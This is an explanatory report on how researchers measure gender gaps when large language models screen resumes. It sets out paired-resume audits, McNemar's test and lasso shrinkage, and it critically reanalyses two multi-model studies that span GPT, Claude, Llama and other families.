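# Gender gaps in resume screening across language model generations and families

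## How a gender gap in resume screening is measured

Resume screening is the stage of hiring at which an employer reads applications and decides whom to contact. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do some of this reading. They learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, much of which comes from a labour market in which men and women hold different jobs, so researchers feared early on that automated screeners would penalise women. Researchers have since tested many models, with conflicting results. Some found that a penalty for women disappeared in newer models, some found that it had become a penalty for men, and others still find it in certain jobs or models. These results raise the questions of whether newer models have stopped penalising women or begun to penalise men, and whether the training that developers add to make models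 helpful and inoffensive caused the change.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, which makes AI screening software, to face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### How a language model screens a resume

A language model processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To screen applications, an employer writes a prompt containing an instruction, the job posting and the application, and treats the model's continuation as the verdict. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and reply with the single word "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice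 of token, to zero, so the program always picked the most likely word. With this setting, a woman's name might lower the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.70 without changing the verdict. The verdict can change only for applications where "yes" and "no" were already close in probability.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a resume and a question, a base model may answer the question or write a second resume, since both are plausible continuations. Developers usually then apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with good answers until it reliably answers. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This report calls all training after the base model "post-training" or, unless stated otherwise,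 "fine-tuning".

A gender gap could come from pretraining or post-training. The base model may learn from its training text that engineers tend to be men. Post-training may then weaken the resulting gap, leave it unchanged, or reverse it so that the model favors women, if the people who rate answers dislike anything that looks like sexism. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested models on applications for teaching jobs. They suspected that post-training caused the disparities they found, but said the cause was unclear. Comparing an old commercial model with its successor can't confirm this, because the two usually also differ in size and training text. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is a cleaner test.

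### The paired-resume audit

A screener's everyday decisions are weak evidence about bias, because the men and women who apply differ in experience and apply for different jobs. The paired-resume audit, also known as a correspondence experiment, removes those differences. The researcher writes a profile to suit a job posting, with schooling, past employers, dates and skills, then makes two copies that differ only in the name, one typically male and the other typically female. The screener receives each copy with the same posting and the same instruction. Any difference in outcomes is due to either the name or chance, so the audit repeats the exercise over thousands of pairs.

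Social scientists devised the method for human employers, who would notice if they received the same resume twice. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, therefore sent their applications a day or two apart and randomised the other details. They gave each pair one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name but assigned sex separately at random, so their gender comparison is across applications, not within pairs. Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, using 1,920 vacancies from the Flemish public employment agency. He made 18 versions of a suitable CV for each vacancy, covering nine ethnic identities and two genders, and ran all 34,560 combinations in about eight hours. Because the model processed each request separately, the CVs for a vacancy could be identical apart from ethnicity and gender,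 which makes the estimate more precise than one from a field experiment of the same size.

The weak point of using names to signal gender is that they can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. Kline and colleagues tested whether employers responded differently to particular first names that signaled the same race and sex, and found no evidence that they did. That result may not hold for language models, so an audit that uses many names for each gender deserves more trust than one that uses a single name for each.

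Some audits of models ask for a score. Lippens, for example, asked how likely the model would be to invite the candidate, from 1 to 100. A score can show small shifts, but someone still has to choose a cut-off for interviews, and the gender gap among those invited can depend on that choice. Other audits ask for a yes or no, which is closer to a real decision but misses any shift too small to change the answer.

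The remaining form puts both candidates in one prompt and asks the model to choose the better one. The model must pick one even if the two are equally good, so a slight preference that would change no yes-or-no verdict can decide every such case. This form also introduces position bias, the tendency to choose a candidate because of the order in which the two are listed, which the researcher has to cancel by running each pair in both orders. It also makes the difference between the candidates obvious. When Lippens asked GPT-3.5 to compare two nearly identical candidates on their ethnic background, it declined, but this safeguard was not triggered when each prompt contained only one candidate. A four-point gap in a forced choice (52% women, 48% men) therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a four-point gap in callback rates, the shares of applications that the screener advances.

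### From pairs to numbers

The gender gap is women's average score or selection rate minus men's on otherwise identical applications. This report calls a negative gap a penalty for women, a gap indistinguishable from zero a null, and a change from negative to positive a reversal. Some studies, including Gao and colleagues', subtract women's results from men's, so this report flips the sign of their figures.

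Take an invented yes-or-no audit of 1,000 pairs:

| | Woman advanced | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Man advanced** | 600 | 40 |
| **Man rejected** | 20 | 340 |

The screener advances 620 women and 640 men, so the callback rates are 62% and 64% and the gap is -2.0 percentage points. In 940 of the 1,000 pairs, both candidates get the same verdict, so the gap comes entirely from the 60 discordant pairs. Only the woman advances in 20 of these and only the man in 40, which gives (20 - 40) / 1,000 = -0.02.

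Could chance produce a split of 40 to 20? McNemar's test answers that from the discordant pairs alone. If gender made no difference, each of them would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, like the toss of a coin. Write b for the pairs in which only the man advances and c for those in which only the woman does. The statistic, in the form that Gao and colleagues use in their audit of fourteen models, is

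(|b - c| - 1)² / (b + c)

where the 1 is a small correction for treating whole counts as a smooth curve. Here it comes to (|40 - 20| - 1)² / 60, or about 6.0. A value above 3.84 would turn up less than 5% of the time by luck, and a value of 6.0 about 1.4% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly -3.5 to -0.5 points.

The size of the gap alone does not show whether it could be due to chance. If an erratic screener advanced only the man in 400 pairs and only the woman in 380, the gap would again be -2.0 points, but McNemar's statistic would fall to about 0.5, which is well within chance. The test also treats the pairs as independent, which they seldom quite are, because most audits use each job posting several times. Gao and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole postings 2,000 times to see how much the gap varied.

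For scores, the usual measure is the standardised paired difference, d_z. The researcher subtracts the man's score from the woman's in each pair, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. If women average half a point less on a 100-point scale and the differences have a standard deviation of 5, d_z is -0.1. Multiplying d_z by the square root of the number of pairs gives the ordinary t statistic, about -3.2 for 1,000 pairs. If a model took exactly one point off nearly every woman, the differences would have almost no spread and d_z would be very large in magnitude, even if nobody lost an interview because of that point. Studies therefore need to report the raw gap as well, because d_z captures how consistent a difference is.

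The last measure, the selection-rate ratio, comes from American employment law. It divides one group's selection rate by the other's, here 620/640, or about 0.97. For almost half a century, American employers and government agencies have used the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to judge whether a hiring procedure has an unlawful disparate impact (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026). Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, a selection rate less than 0.8 times that of the most-selected group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule's federal standing is now uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The regulatory agenda described by the National Law Review projected a final rescission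 of the Guidelines' interpretive parts for November 2026.

A ratio and a gap in percentage points can lead to different conclusions. Selection rates of 64% and 62% pass the four-fifths test easily, while rates of 10% and just under 8% fail it, even though the gap is about two points in both cases. The rule also concerns real applicants, who differ in many ways, whereas an audit holds qualifications fixed and so comes closer to testing for what lawyers call disparate treatment. Meeting the four-fifths threshold gives an employer little protection against a claim of disparate treatment because, as Kline and colleagues observe, an employer nominally breaks the law whenever its decision to contact someone depends on the applicant's perceived sex.

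### What human recruiters do

In field experiments, human recruiters do not penalise women on average, although the fear that models will copy human bias assumes they do. Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. Employers contacted women 0.02 percentage points more often than men, with a standard error of 0.30, which rules out an average gap much larger than half a point in either direction. But the gap varied considerably across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points after correction for sampling noise. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Clothing shops tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men, though less strongly.

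The type of job accounts for much of this unevenness. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed 57 experiments from many countries. The average gap was +1.2 points, but they considered this figure of only marginal interest because it depends on which jobs researchers happened to test. They then compared the gap in each occupation with the share of its workers who are women. The fitted line rises from -3.02 points in occupations with no women to +5.13 in those with only women, and crosses zero at about 37% women. Single experiments rarely have enough data to detect this relationship. Of the 37 experiments for which they could estimate a slope, only seven gave a statistically significant one.

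Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, found similar results in 37 American studies. There was no significant gap overall, and the direction of the gap followed the share of women in the occupation. Men who applied for nursing jobs received fewer than half as many callbacks as women. The estimates for engineering and law favored men, but there were too few data to rule out no gap. The link with occupation was clear for white applicants but not for Black applicants.

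It is less clear how much of the penalty against women in male-dominated jobs remains today. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer and colleagues, 2023) pooled 85 field audits from 1976 to 2020. It found that from 2009 the bias against women in male-typed and mixed jobs had disappeared, or even slightly reversed, while the bias against men in female-typed jobs had held steady for decades. According to the news site PsyPost, men's odds of a callback across the whole period were 0.75 times women's in female-typed jobs and 0.97 times in all others. The disappearance of bias against women is hard to reconcile with Galos and Coppock's results, since much of their evidence also dates from after 2005. The way jobs are grouped may explain part of the conflict. On Galos and Coppock's line, the gap is -2.2 points in an occupation with 10% women and +1.1 points in one with 50% women, so a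 category that mixes the two will show a gap near zero even if the penalty in the first is real. Park and Oh found no significant trend over time, but most of their studies date from after 2010, so they were unlikely to detect one.

The better-supported half of the human pattern is the preference for women in jobs that women already dominate. A model that reproduced the human pattern would have an average gap near zero or a little above, with women ahead in nursing and clerical work and perhaps behind in engineering. A uniform penalty for either women or men would depart from the behaviour of recent employers. Models' scores also vary by occupation, so the choice of jobs can change an audit's overall result for models as well as for people. On the same fitted line, an employer tested only in occupations with 90% women would show a gap of +4.3 points.

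## Twelve model versions in four families: a gap that shrinks to zero

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models treat men and women more equally by giving the same applications to successive versions of the same models. They tested twelve models from four families: Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mistral 7B, 01.AI's Yi and OpenAI's GPT. They concluded that recent models had reduced gender and racial bias, while bias over where candidates had studied remained. In their figures, however, the gender gap falls to zero only in Llama and Yi. It never appears in GPT, and it keeps changing direction in Mistral. The largest gap to disappear had favoured women.

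### The design

Iso and colleagues used a private collection of real resumes paired with job descriptions, each pair labeled as a match or a non-match. They drew five matching and five non-matching pairs for each of 40 occupations, 400 pairs in all, and made 80 variants of each pair by changing the candidate's name and colleges. The names came from eight locales, including the United States, Mexico, Ghana and Japan, with five male and five female names for each. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known institutions. Each of the twelve models scored all 32,000 variants, for a total of 384,000 scores.

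Each prompt contained one resume, one job description and instructions to return only a score from 1 (a poor match) to 10 (an excellent match). The model scored one candidate at a time, so position bias could not arise. Model size stays nearly constant within each open family, at 65 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for Llama, 34 billion for Yi and 7 billion for Mistral. This removes one of the usual differences between an old model and its successor.

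The researchers measured screening ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching resume scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. A perfect screener has an AUC of 1.0, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. To measure bias, they used L1-regularised regression (the lasso) to estimate how much a woman's name changed the score compared with a man's, so a positive coefficient favours women. The lasso sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers counted a model as biased in an occupation if its gender coefficient was not zero.

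### Results by family

The table gives approximate AUCs and average gender coefficients for male-dominated, balanced and female-dominated occupations. If the researchers left the scores in their original units, a coefficient of 0.1 is a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale.

| Model | AUC | Male-dominated | Balanced | Female-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.5 | +0.0014 | +0.1209 | +0.0036 |
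| Llama 2 | 0.5 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0308 |
| Llama 3 | 0.9 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 0.5 | -0.0041 | +0.0498 | -0.0075 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 0.8 | +0.0245 | -0.0466 | -0.0443 |
| Mistral v0.3 | below v0.2 | +0.0055 | +0.0011 | +0.0231 |
| Yi 1.0 | 0.5 | -0.0127 | -0.0191 | +0.0115 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.8 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
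| GPT-4-turbo | 0.9 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

Llama 1 showed a gender effect in about 60% of occupations, while the averages for Llama 3 and 3.1 showed none. Iso and colleagues call this a major improvement, and a gap of zero is fairer than a gap in either direction. But all three of Llama 1's averages are positive, so it did not penalize women on average. It may still have penalized them in some occupations, because an average near zero, like the one for male-dominated jobs, can come from gaps that cancel.

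The paper's discussion does not always match its table. It describes Llama 1 as favouring women in female-dominated jobs, perhaps to counterbalance bias in society, but the coefficient for those jobs is only 0.0036, compared with 0.1209 for balanced jobs. It also describes Yi 1.5 as slightly favouring women in female-dominated jobs and disadvantaging them elsewhere, but the table has zeros for Yi 1.5. The description fits Yi 1.0, so the researchers may have mixed up the two versions.

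Yi is the only family that goes from a penalty for women to no detectable gap. Yi 1.0 scored women lower in male-dominated and balanced jobs and higher in female-dominated ones, roughly the pattern that field experiments find among human recruiters. These differences were very small, between 0.01 and 0.02 points.

The Mistral models show no trend. Version 0.2 penalised women in balanced and female-dominated jobs, while version 0.3 slightly favoured them in every type of job. Iso and colleagues suggest that Mistral's architecture or training data may be the cause. Size is another possible explanation, since the Mistral models have a fifth as many parameters as the Yi models and about a tenth as many as the Llamas.

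The GPT models show no trend either, because GPT-3.5-turbo already had coefficients of zero. The study therefore can't show that OpenAI reduced a gender gap between versions.

### Poor screeners can look biased or fair

Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral v0.1 and Yi 1.0 could barely distinguish matching resumes from non-matching ones. An AUC near 0.5 can occur when a model gives almost everyone the same score, so a name has little effect on it. It can also occur when scores vary widely but have little relation to the resume, in which case men's and women's scores will differ by chance.

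Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found an example of the first kind. He asked eight consumer AI services to rate resumes out of 100, with different names or with the name removed. For two of the three jobs, xAI's Grok 3 gave every combination of race and gender the same average rating as the nameless resume. Webster then tested the services on resumes written for other jobs. For a human resources manager post, Grok 3 gave 92 to a human resources candidate, 92 to a call-centre manager at a bank and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o, the free version of ChatGPT at the time, gave them 83, 61 and 24. Webster calls Grok's equal treatment of the groups an "illusion of neutrality" that arose because the model hardly distinguished between candidates.

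Llama 2 may be a similar case. Its gender coefficients were much smaller than Llama 1's overall, but it was no better at matching resumes to jobs.

Llama 1's gap could be due to chance. Each occupation has 800 scores per model, 400 for each gender. If a model's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between the two groups has a standard error of 0.14 points, so a gap of 0.12 in one occupation would be unremarkable. An average over a dozen occupations would have a standard error of only about 0.04, so this kind of random variation is a weaker explanation for the average gap of 0.12 in balanced jobs. But the same 80 names appear in every occupation. If Llama 1 scored a few of them higher or lower for reasons unrelated to gender, the effect would repeat across occupations and would not average out.

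Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the AUC rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 and the remaining gender gap disappeared. Yi changed in the same way. Newer versions may be less biased or just less erratic. Comparing models of similar ability avoids this problem. GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral v0.2 both had AUCs of about 0.8, but GPT-3.5-turbo's coefficients were zero and Mistral's were not. Mistral v0.2's penalty for women, just under 0.05 points in two of the three groups, is therefore harder to dismiss as noise from a model that screens resumes poorly.

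### How the lasso turns a small gap into zero

The zeros for Llama 3, Yi 1.5 and GPT don't have this problem, because those models could screen resumes. But the regression creates a different problem for them.

Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that fit the scores best. The lasso also charges for each coefficient in proportion to its size, at a rate that the researcher sets and that statisticians write as λ. Suppose gender is the only predictor, on a standard scale, and ordinary regression gives a gap of g. The lasso then looks for the coefficient β that minimises

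½(β - g)² + λ|β|

The first term pulls β towards the observed gap, and the second pulls it towards zero. If g is positive, setting the slope to zero gives β = g - λ, but this works only while g is larger than λ. For any smaller gap, moving away from zero costs more than it gains, so the best β is exactly zero. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, give the general solution:

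β = sign(g) · max(|g| - λ, 0)

where sign(g) is +1 or -1. In an invented example with λ = 0.05, men average 7.00 points:

| Women's average | Observed gap | Lasso coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 6.80 | -0.20 | -0.15 |
| 6.94 | -0.06 | -0.01 |
| 6.96 | -0.04 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the lasso reports a real penalty as zero. It also understates the gaps it keeps, so the observed gaps behind Llama 1's coefficients were probably larger than the printed ones. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, a 2024 textbook, advises against treating the variables the lasso drops as having no effect, because the method tends to drop variables whose true effects are small but not zero.

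The cut-off equals λ only on the standard scale. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *L1-Regularization* show that in general it is λ divided by a number that depends on the set-up. If a program minimises half the average squared error, and the researcher codes men as 0 and women as 1 in equal numbers, that number is 1/4. A λ of 0.05 would then shrink every gap of up to 0.20 points to zero.

Iso and colleagues do not report λ or how they chose it, and they give no standard errors. They call the gender effects statistically significant in one caption, but their stated criterion was only that the lasso left a coefficient nonzero. The count of biased occupations therefore depends heavily on λ. If λ were zero, any gap would count and an erratic model would look biased in nearly all 40 occupations, whereas a large enough λ would make every model look fair.

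Researchers often choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts scores held back from the fitting. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) notes that this can work well for prediction but be unreliable for deciding which variables matter. With resume scores, it could also make better screeners look less biased. If a model gave 8 to matching resumes and 3 to the others, a gender gap of 0.1 points would account for less than a two-thousandth of the variance in its scores. Unless the regression also accounted for which resume each score belonged to, including gender would barely improve its predictions, and cross-validation might drop it. The same gap would be easier to detect in a poor screener that gave most resumes similar scores, because those scores would vary less. Iso and colleagues do not describe any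 such adjustment, so the newer models' ability to screen may have made their gender gaps harder to detect.

### What 0.0000 means for GPT-4o

A printed 0.0000 for GPT-4o could mean that the model gave men and women identical scores. This is quite possible, since it answered with ratings on a ten-point scale, and a slight preference might not change the rating. It could also mean that GPT-4o had gaps in one or both directions that all fell below the cut-off. A large and consistent gap is unlikely unless λ was very high. GPT-4o kept a coefficient of +0.0097 for graduates of women's colleges in female-dominated jobs, which suggests that λ was not that high. But without λ or a standard error, nobody can say how large a gender gap the zero rules out. The near-zero average that Kline and colleagues found among human employers is more informative because it came with a margin of error.

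Even a gap below the cut-off could matter to applicants. A gap of -0.04 arises if 4 in every 100 resumes score one point lower with a woman's name than with a man's. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7, and those four resumes score 6 instead of 7, the callback gap is -4 percentage points. That is larger than the penalty that Galos and Coppock's fitted line predicts for human employers in an occupation with no women. If the four resumes score 3 instead of 4, the callback gap is zero.

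The names probably hid part of any gap as well. In the printed list of Mexican names, four of the five "female" names have a man's first name, such as Rodrigo or Renato, and three of the five "male" names have a woman's, such as Lucía or Juana. The Ghanaian list has the same proportions, and the Zulu and Chinese lists are also mixed. The researchers generated the names with a program called Faker. One of the "female" Mexican names begins with "Sr(a).", which Faker's *Locale es_MX* gives as a prefix for names of unspecified gender, so they may have forgotten to request a gender for some locales. If the other four lists are correct and the labels in these four are unrelated to gender, the study measured half of any true gap. A true gap of 0.08 would then be measured as 0.04, which is below the 0.05 cut-off and so would count as zero. All twelve models received the same names, so the mixed lists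 can't explain why only some models showed a gap, but they do make every zero weaker evidence that there was no gap.

Other evidence on GPT-4o is at least as consistent with a small preference for women as with no gender gap. In Webster's results, women average 0.1 to 0.4 points out of 100 more than men across racial groups, depending on the job. He had only 27 ratings per gender for each job, too few to show whether so small a difference is real. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that larger audits have found that leading models, including GPT-4o, favour women.

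A resume can also signal gender through the college it lists. According to Webster, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it learned to mark down graduates of two all-women colleges. In the study by Iso and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo showed no detectable gap for women's names, but it scored graduates of women's colleges slightly lower than Ivy League graduates in all three groups of occupations, by 0.009 to 0.018. Llama 3.1 also scored them lower in all three groups, by 0.003 to 0.034. Because the comparison is with Ivy League universities, prestige may explain these results better than gender does. Comparing women's colleges with mixed colleges of similar prestige would help separate the two.

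### Base models or instruction-tuned models

Iso and colleagues do not say which of their Llama, Mistral and Yi models were base models and which were instruction-tuned. Developers usually add "chat" or "instruct" to a tuned version's name, and the paper's labels, such as "Llama3-70B" and "Mistral-7B-v0.2", include neither. This suggests base models, but researchers often shorten names. The prompt doesn't settle the question either, because it ended with a request for a rating, and a base model could plausibly continue that text with a number. The status is reasonably clear only for the original Llama, which Meta released as a base model, and for OpenAI's three models, which had all been through post-training.

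This omission makes it harder to tell what closed the gap. If all the Llamas were base models, the gap disappeared without instruction tuning, and the cause must lie in pretraining, perhaps in more or better text. If Llama 3 was a tuned model, tuning could have produced both the higher AUC and the zero coefficients. The study can't separate these explanations because it did not test any model both before and after post-training. It also included no GPT base model, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5-turbo never had a gap or lost it in post-training.

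## Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026: a gap that changes sign

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger audit than Iso and colleagues, and they report margins of error. Their fourteen models were released between May 2023 and April 2026, and they tested thirteen for gender gaps. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, penalised women by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve newer models, ten favoured women and two showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias changed direction between generations of models. Their measurements of individual models are precise, but their conclusion about generations is weaker because only one model represents 2023.

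### How the audit worked

Gao and colleagues sampled 6,007 entry-level American job postings to match the mix of large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. They identified entry-level jobs by words in the title, such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant". For each of the 6,006 postings they kept, they wrote four candidate profiles with schools, grades and past employers. They gave each profile a Black man's, a Black woman's, a White man's and a White woman's name in turn. Comparing the man with the woman of the same race gives two gender pairs per profile, so each model judged 6,006 × 4 × 2 = 48,048 pairs.

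The prompt showed the company, job title, location and posting date, followed by one profile. It listed no duties or requirements, so the model had to infer from the title what the job needed. It also didn't indicate how many candidates the employer wanted to call. Each model therefore applied its own standard. Claude 3 Haiku advanced 25% of candidates, while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%.

The researchers gave every model the same prompt at temperature zero. They also turned off the hidden reasoning that GPT-5 family models can do before answering, so the result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold for an employer who leaves reasoning on.

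### The results

The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which only the woman advanced divided by the number in which only the man did. A ratio of 1 means that changing the name helped women as often as it helped men.

| Model | Released | Callback rate | Gender gap in points (95% interval) | Only woman advanced | Only man advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | -1.92 (-2.13 to -1.71) | 827 | 1,750 | 0.47 |
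| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | +5.80 (+5.48 to +6.12) | 3,926 | 1,137 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 57% | +1.85 (+1.65 to +2.04) | 1,484 | 597 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 35% | +0.84 (+0.52 to +1.18) | 3,503 | 3,097 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 51% | +0.53 (+0.34 to +0.72) | 1,087 | 834 | 1.30 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 45% | +0.03 (-0.22 to +0.29) | 1,886 | 1,873 | 1.01 |
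| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 45% | +0.68 (+0.43 to +0.93) | 2,008 | 1,681 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 46% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.41) | 3,008 | 1,991 | 1.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | +0.41 (+0.23 to +0.59) | 1,016 | 819 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | +0.63 (+0.42 to +0.85) | 1,502 | 1,200 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 81% | -0.11 (-0.35 to +0.14) | 1,684 | 1,738 | 0.97 |
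| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | +0.18 (+0.03 to +0.34) | 586 | 499 | 1.17 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | +0.67 (+0.43 to +0.91) | 1,531 | 1,208 | 1.27 |

The fourteenth model, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, has results only for race. Gemma 4's small preference for women is no longer statistically significant once Gao and colleagues correct for testing many models, but the other nine preferences are.

Most of the preferences for women are small. The median gap among the twelve newer models is about +0.65 points, and only Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini exceed one point. On Galos and Coppock's fitted line, human employers would show a gap of +0.65 points in an occupation where 45% of workers are women.

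GPT-3.5-turbo's penalty for women is harder to explain as a copy of human behaviour than its preference for White names. The model favoured White names by 2.12 points, and Gao and colleagues point out that employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment did much the same. But those employers had an average gender gap of almost exactly zero, so if the model learned its penalty for women from human text, it did not learn it from how recruiters at such companies have recently behaved.

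The intervals for the two null results exclude a gap of more than about a third of a point in either direction. Names can still affect individual verdicts even when a model shows no clear overall gap. GPT-5.4-mini gave the man and the woman different verdicts in 3,422 pairs (7.1%), compared with 4.3% for GPT-4o-mini, which clearly favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini's differences favoured men and women about equally often. Particular names may have affected its verdicts for reasons unrelated to gender, or it may have favoured men for some jobs and women for others. Gao and colleagues do not break the gender gap down by occupation, so their results can't separate these possibilities.

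### Three families

Three developers have an older and a newer model in the panel under the same family name. OpenAI's models show the most striking changes. The gap was -1.92 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, +1.85 for GPT-4o-mini and -0.11 for GPT-5.4-mini. The penalty for women became a preference of almost the same size and then nearly disappeared. The intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain either change.

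The gap in Anthropic's models fell from +5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku to +0.41 in Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest change in any family. The change appears in every measure. The name changed the verdict in 10.5% of pairs for the older model and 3.8% for the newer one, and the ratio fell from 3.45 to 1.24. An employer who replaced the older model with the newer one would have removed nearly all of the penalty for men.

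The estimated gap also fell in Meta's Llama models, but by less, from +0.84 points for Llama 3.1 8B to +0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B. It may not have changed, because the difference of 0.3 points has a margin of about 0.4 either way if the two estimates are treated as independent. Llama 3.1 8B's verdict depended on the name in 13.7% of pairs, the highest share of any model, but in those pairs it favoured the woman only 1.13 times as often as the man. Llama 3.3 70B's verdict depended on the name in only 4.0% of pairs, but the ratio in favour of women was higher, at 1.30.

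Results from successive GPT and Claude models suggest that models first penalised women, then favoured them, and later moved towards equal treatment. Only the GPT family shows the change from penalising women to favouring them, because the panel has no 2023 models from Anthropic or Meta. The later move towards equal treatment has more support because it appears in two families.

### Equal gaps at unequal callback rates

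Callback rates as far apart as 25% and 91% make gaps in points hard to compare. If the printed callback rates are averages over men and women, the rates for each gender follow from the gap:

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women advanced | 90.0% | 57.9% | 27.9% |
| Men advanced | 92.0% | 56.1% | 22.1% |
| Lower callback rate ÷ higher | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Higher rejection rate ÷ lower | 1.24 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
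| Women's odds ÷ men's odds | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.36 |

Claude 3 Haiku is the only one of the thirteen models that falls below the four-fifths threshold, and it disadvantages men. Rounding doesn't change this, because the ratio is below 0.8 for any callback rate that rounds to 25%. GPT-3.5-turbo is well above the threshold, with a ratio of 0.98 for women.

The gaps look different when measured by rejections instead of callbacks. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10% of women and 8% of men, so a woman was 24% more likely to be rejected than an equally qualified man. Claude 3 Haiku rejected most applicants of both sexes, and men were only 8% more likely to be rejected than women. The ratio of callbacks matters more when an employer has many applicants and few interviews. When the screener only removes a few unsuitable candidates, the ratio of rejections better describes what applicants face.

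A group's odds are the share advanced divided by the share rejected, and the ratio of women's odds to men's shows the same size of gap whether one counts acceptances or rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of -1.92 points means that women's odds were about 21% lower than men's, while GPT-4o-mini's gap of +1.85 points means that they were only 8% higher. The difference arises because GPT-3.5-turbo's 91% callback rate leaves little room for a gap in points. With the same odds ratio at a 50% callback rate, its gap would be about -5.9 points, roughly as large as Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women. An employer who told GPT-3.5-turbo to be more selective might therefore have seen a much larger penalty for women, although nobody knows whether the odds ratio would have stayed the same.

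The ratio of discordant pairs covers only the cases where the name decides the outcome, and compares how often it helps men with how often it helps women. GPT-3.5-turbo favors men by 2.1 to 1 and GPT-4o-mini favors women by 2.5 to 1, so the two are about equally lopsided. The direction of each gap is the same on every measure, so the change of sign in the GPT family is not an artefact of callback rates, although the size of the change depends on the measure.

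One callback rate in the paper looks wrong. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race results and 45% in the gender results, although both used the same postings and profiles. The gender results include each profile as both a man and a woman, but the gender gap was under one point, so the mix of men and women can't explain the 32-point difference. Unreadable answers can't explain it either. Gao and colleagues dropped answers without a "yes" or "no", but they must have dropped very few, because the printed gaps equal the discordant counts divided by the full number of pairs. The two runs probably differed in some setting, or one of the figures is an error.

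The two sets of results also have different rates for GPT-4o-mini (48% and 57%) and Llama 3.1 8B (42% and 35%), but matching rates for GPT-3.5-turbo and both Claude models. A difference between runs would not by itself create a gender gap, because the man and the woman in each pair presumably went through the same run. It does, however, make the results for GPT-oss-120b less reliable until someone repeats them.

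### What a release date stands for

The case for a change between generations depends on GPT-3.5-turbo being typical of 2023 models. The audit can't show that it was, because it tested no other model from that year. Iso and colleagues found no gender effect in a model of the same name, and results from other audits of GPT-3.5 also differ.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo model that Gao and colleagues tested may not even have been a 2023 model. They date it to May 2023, as does *OpenAI*, the GPT-3.5 Turbo page on OpenRouter, one of the services they used to access their models. But OpenAI has used the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" for several versions. In early 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced that the name would switch automatically from a June 2023 version to a new one. A customer on OpenAI's user forum dated the switch to 16 February 2024 and complained in a post that month that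 the model had got worse at a task it used to do.

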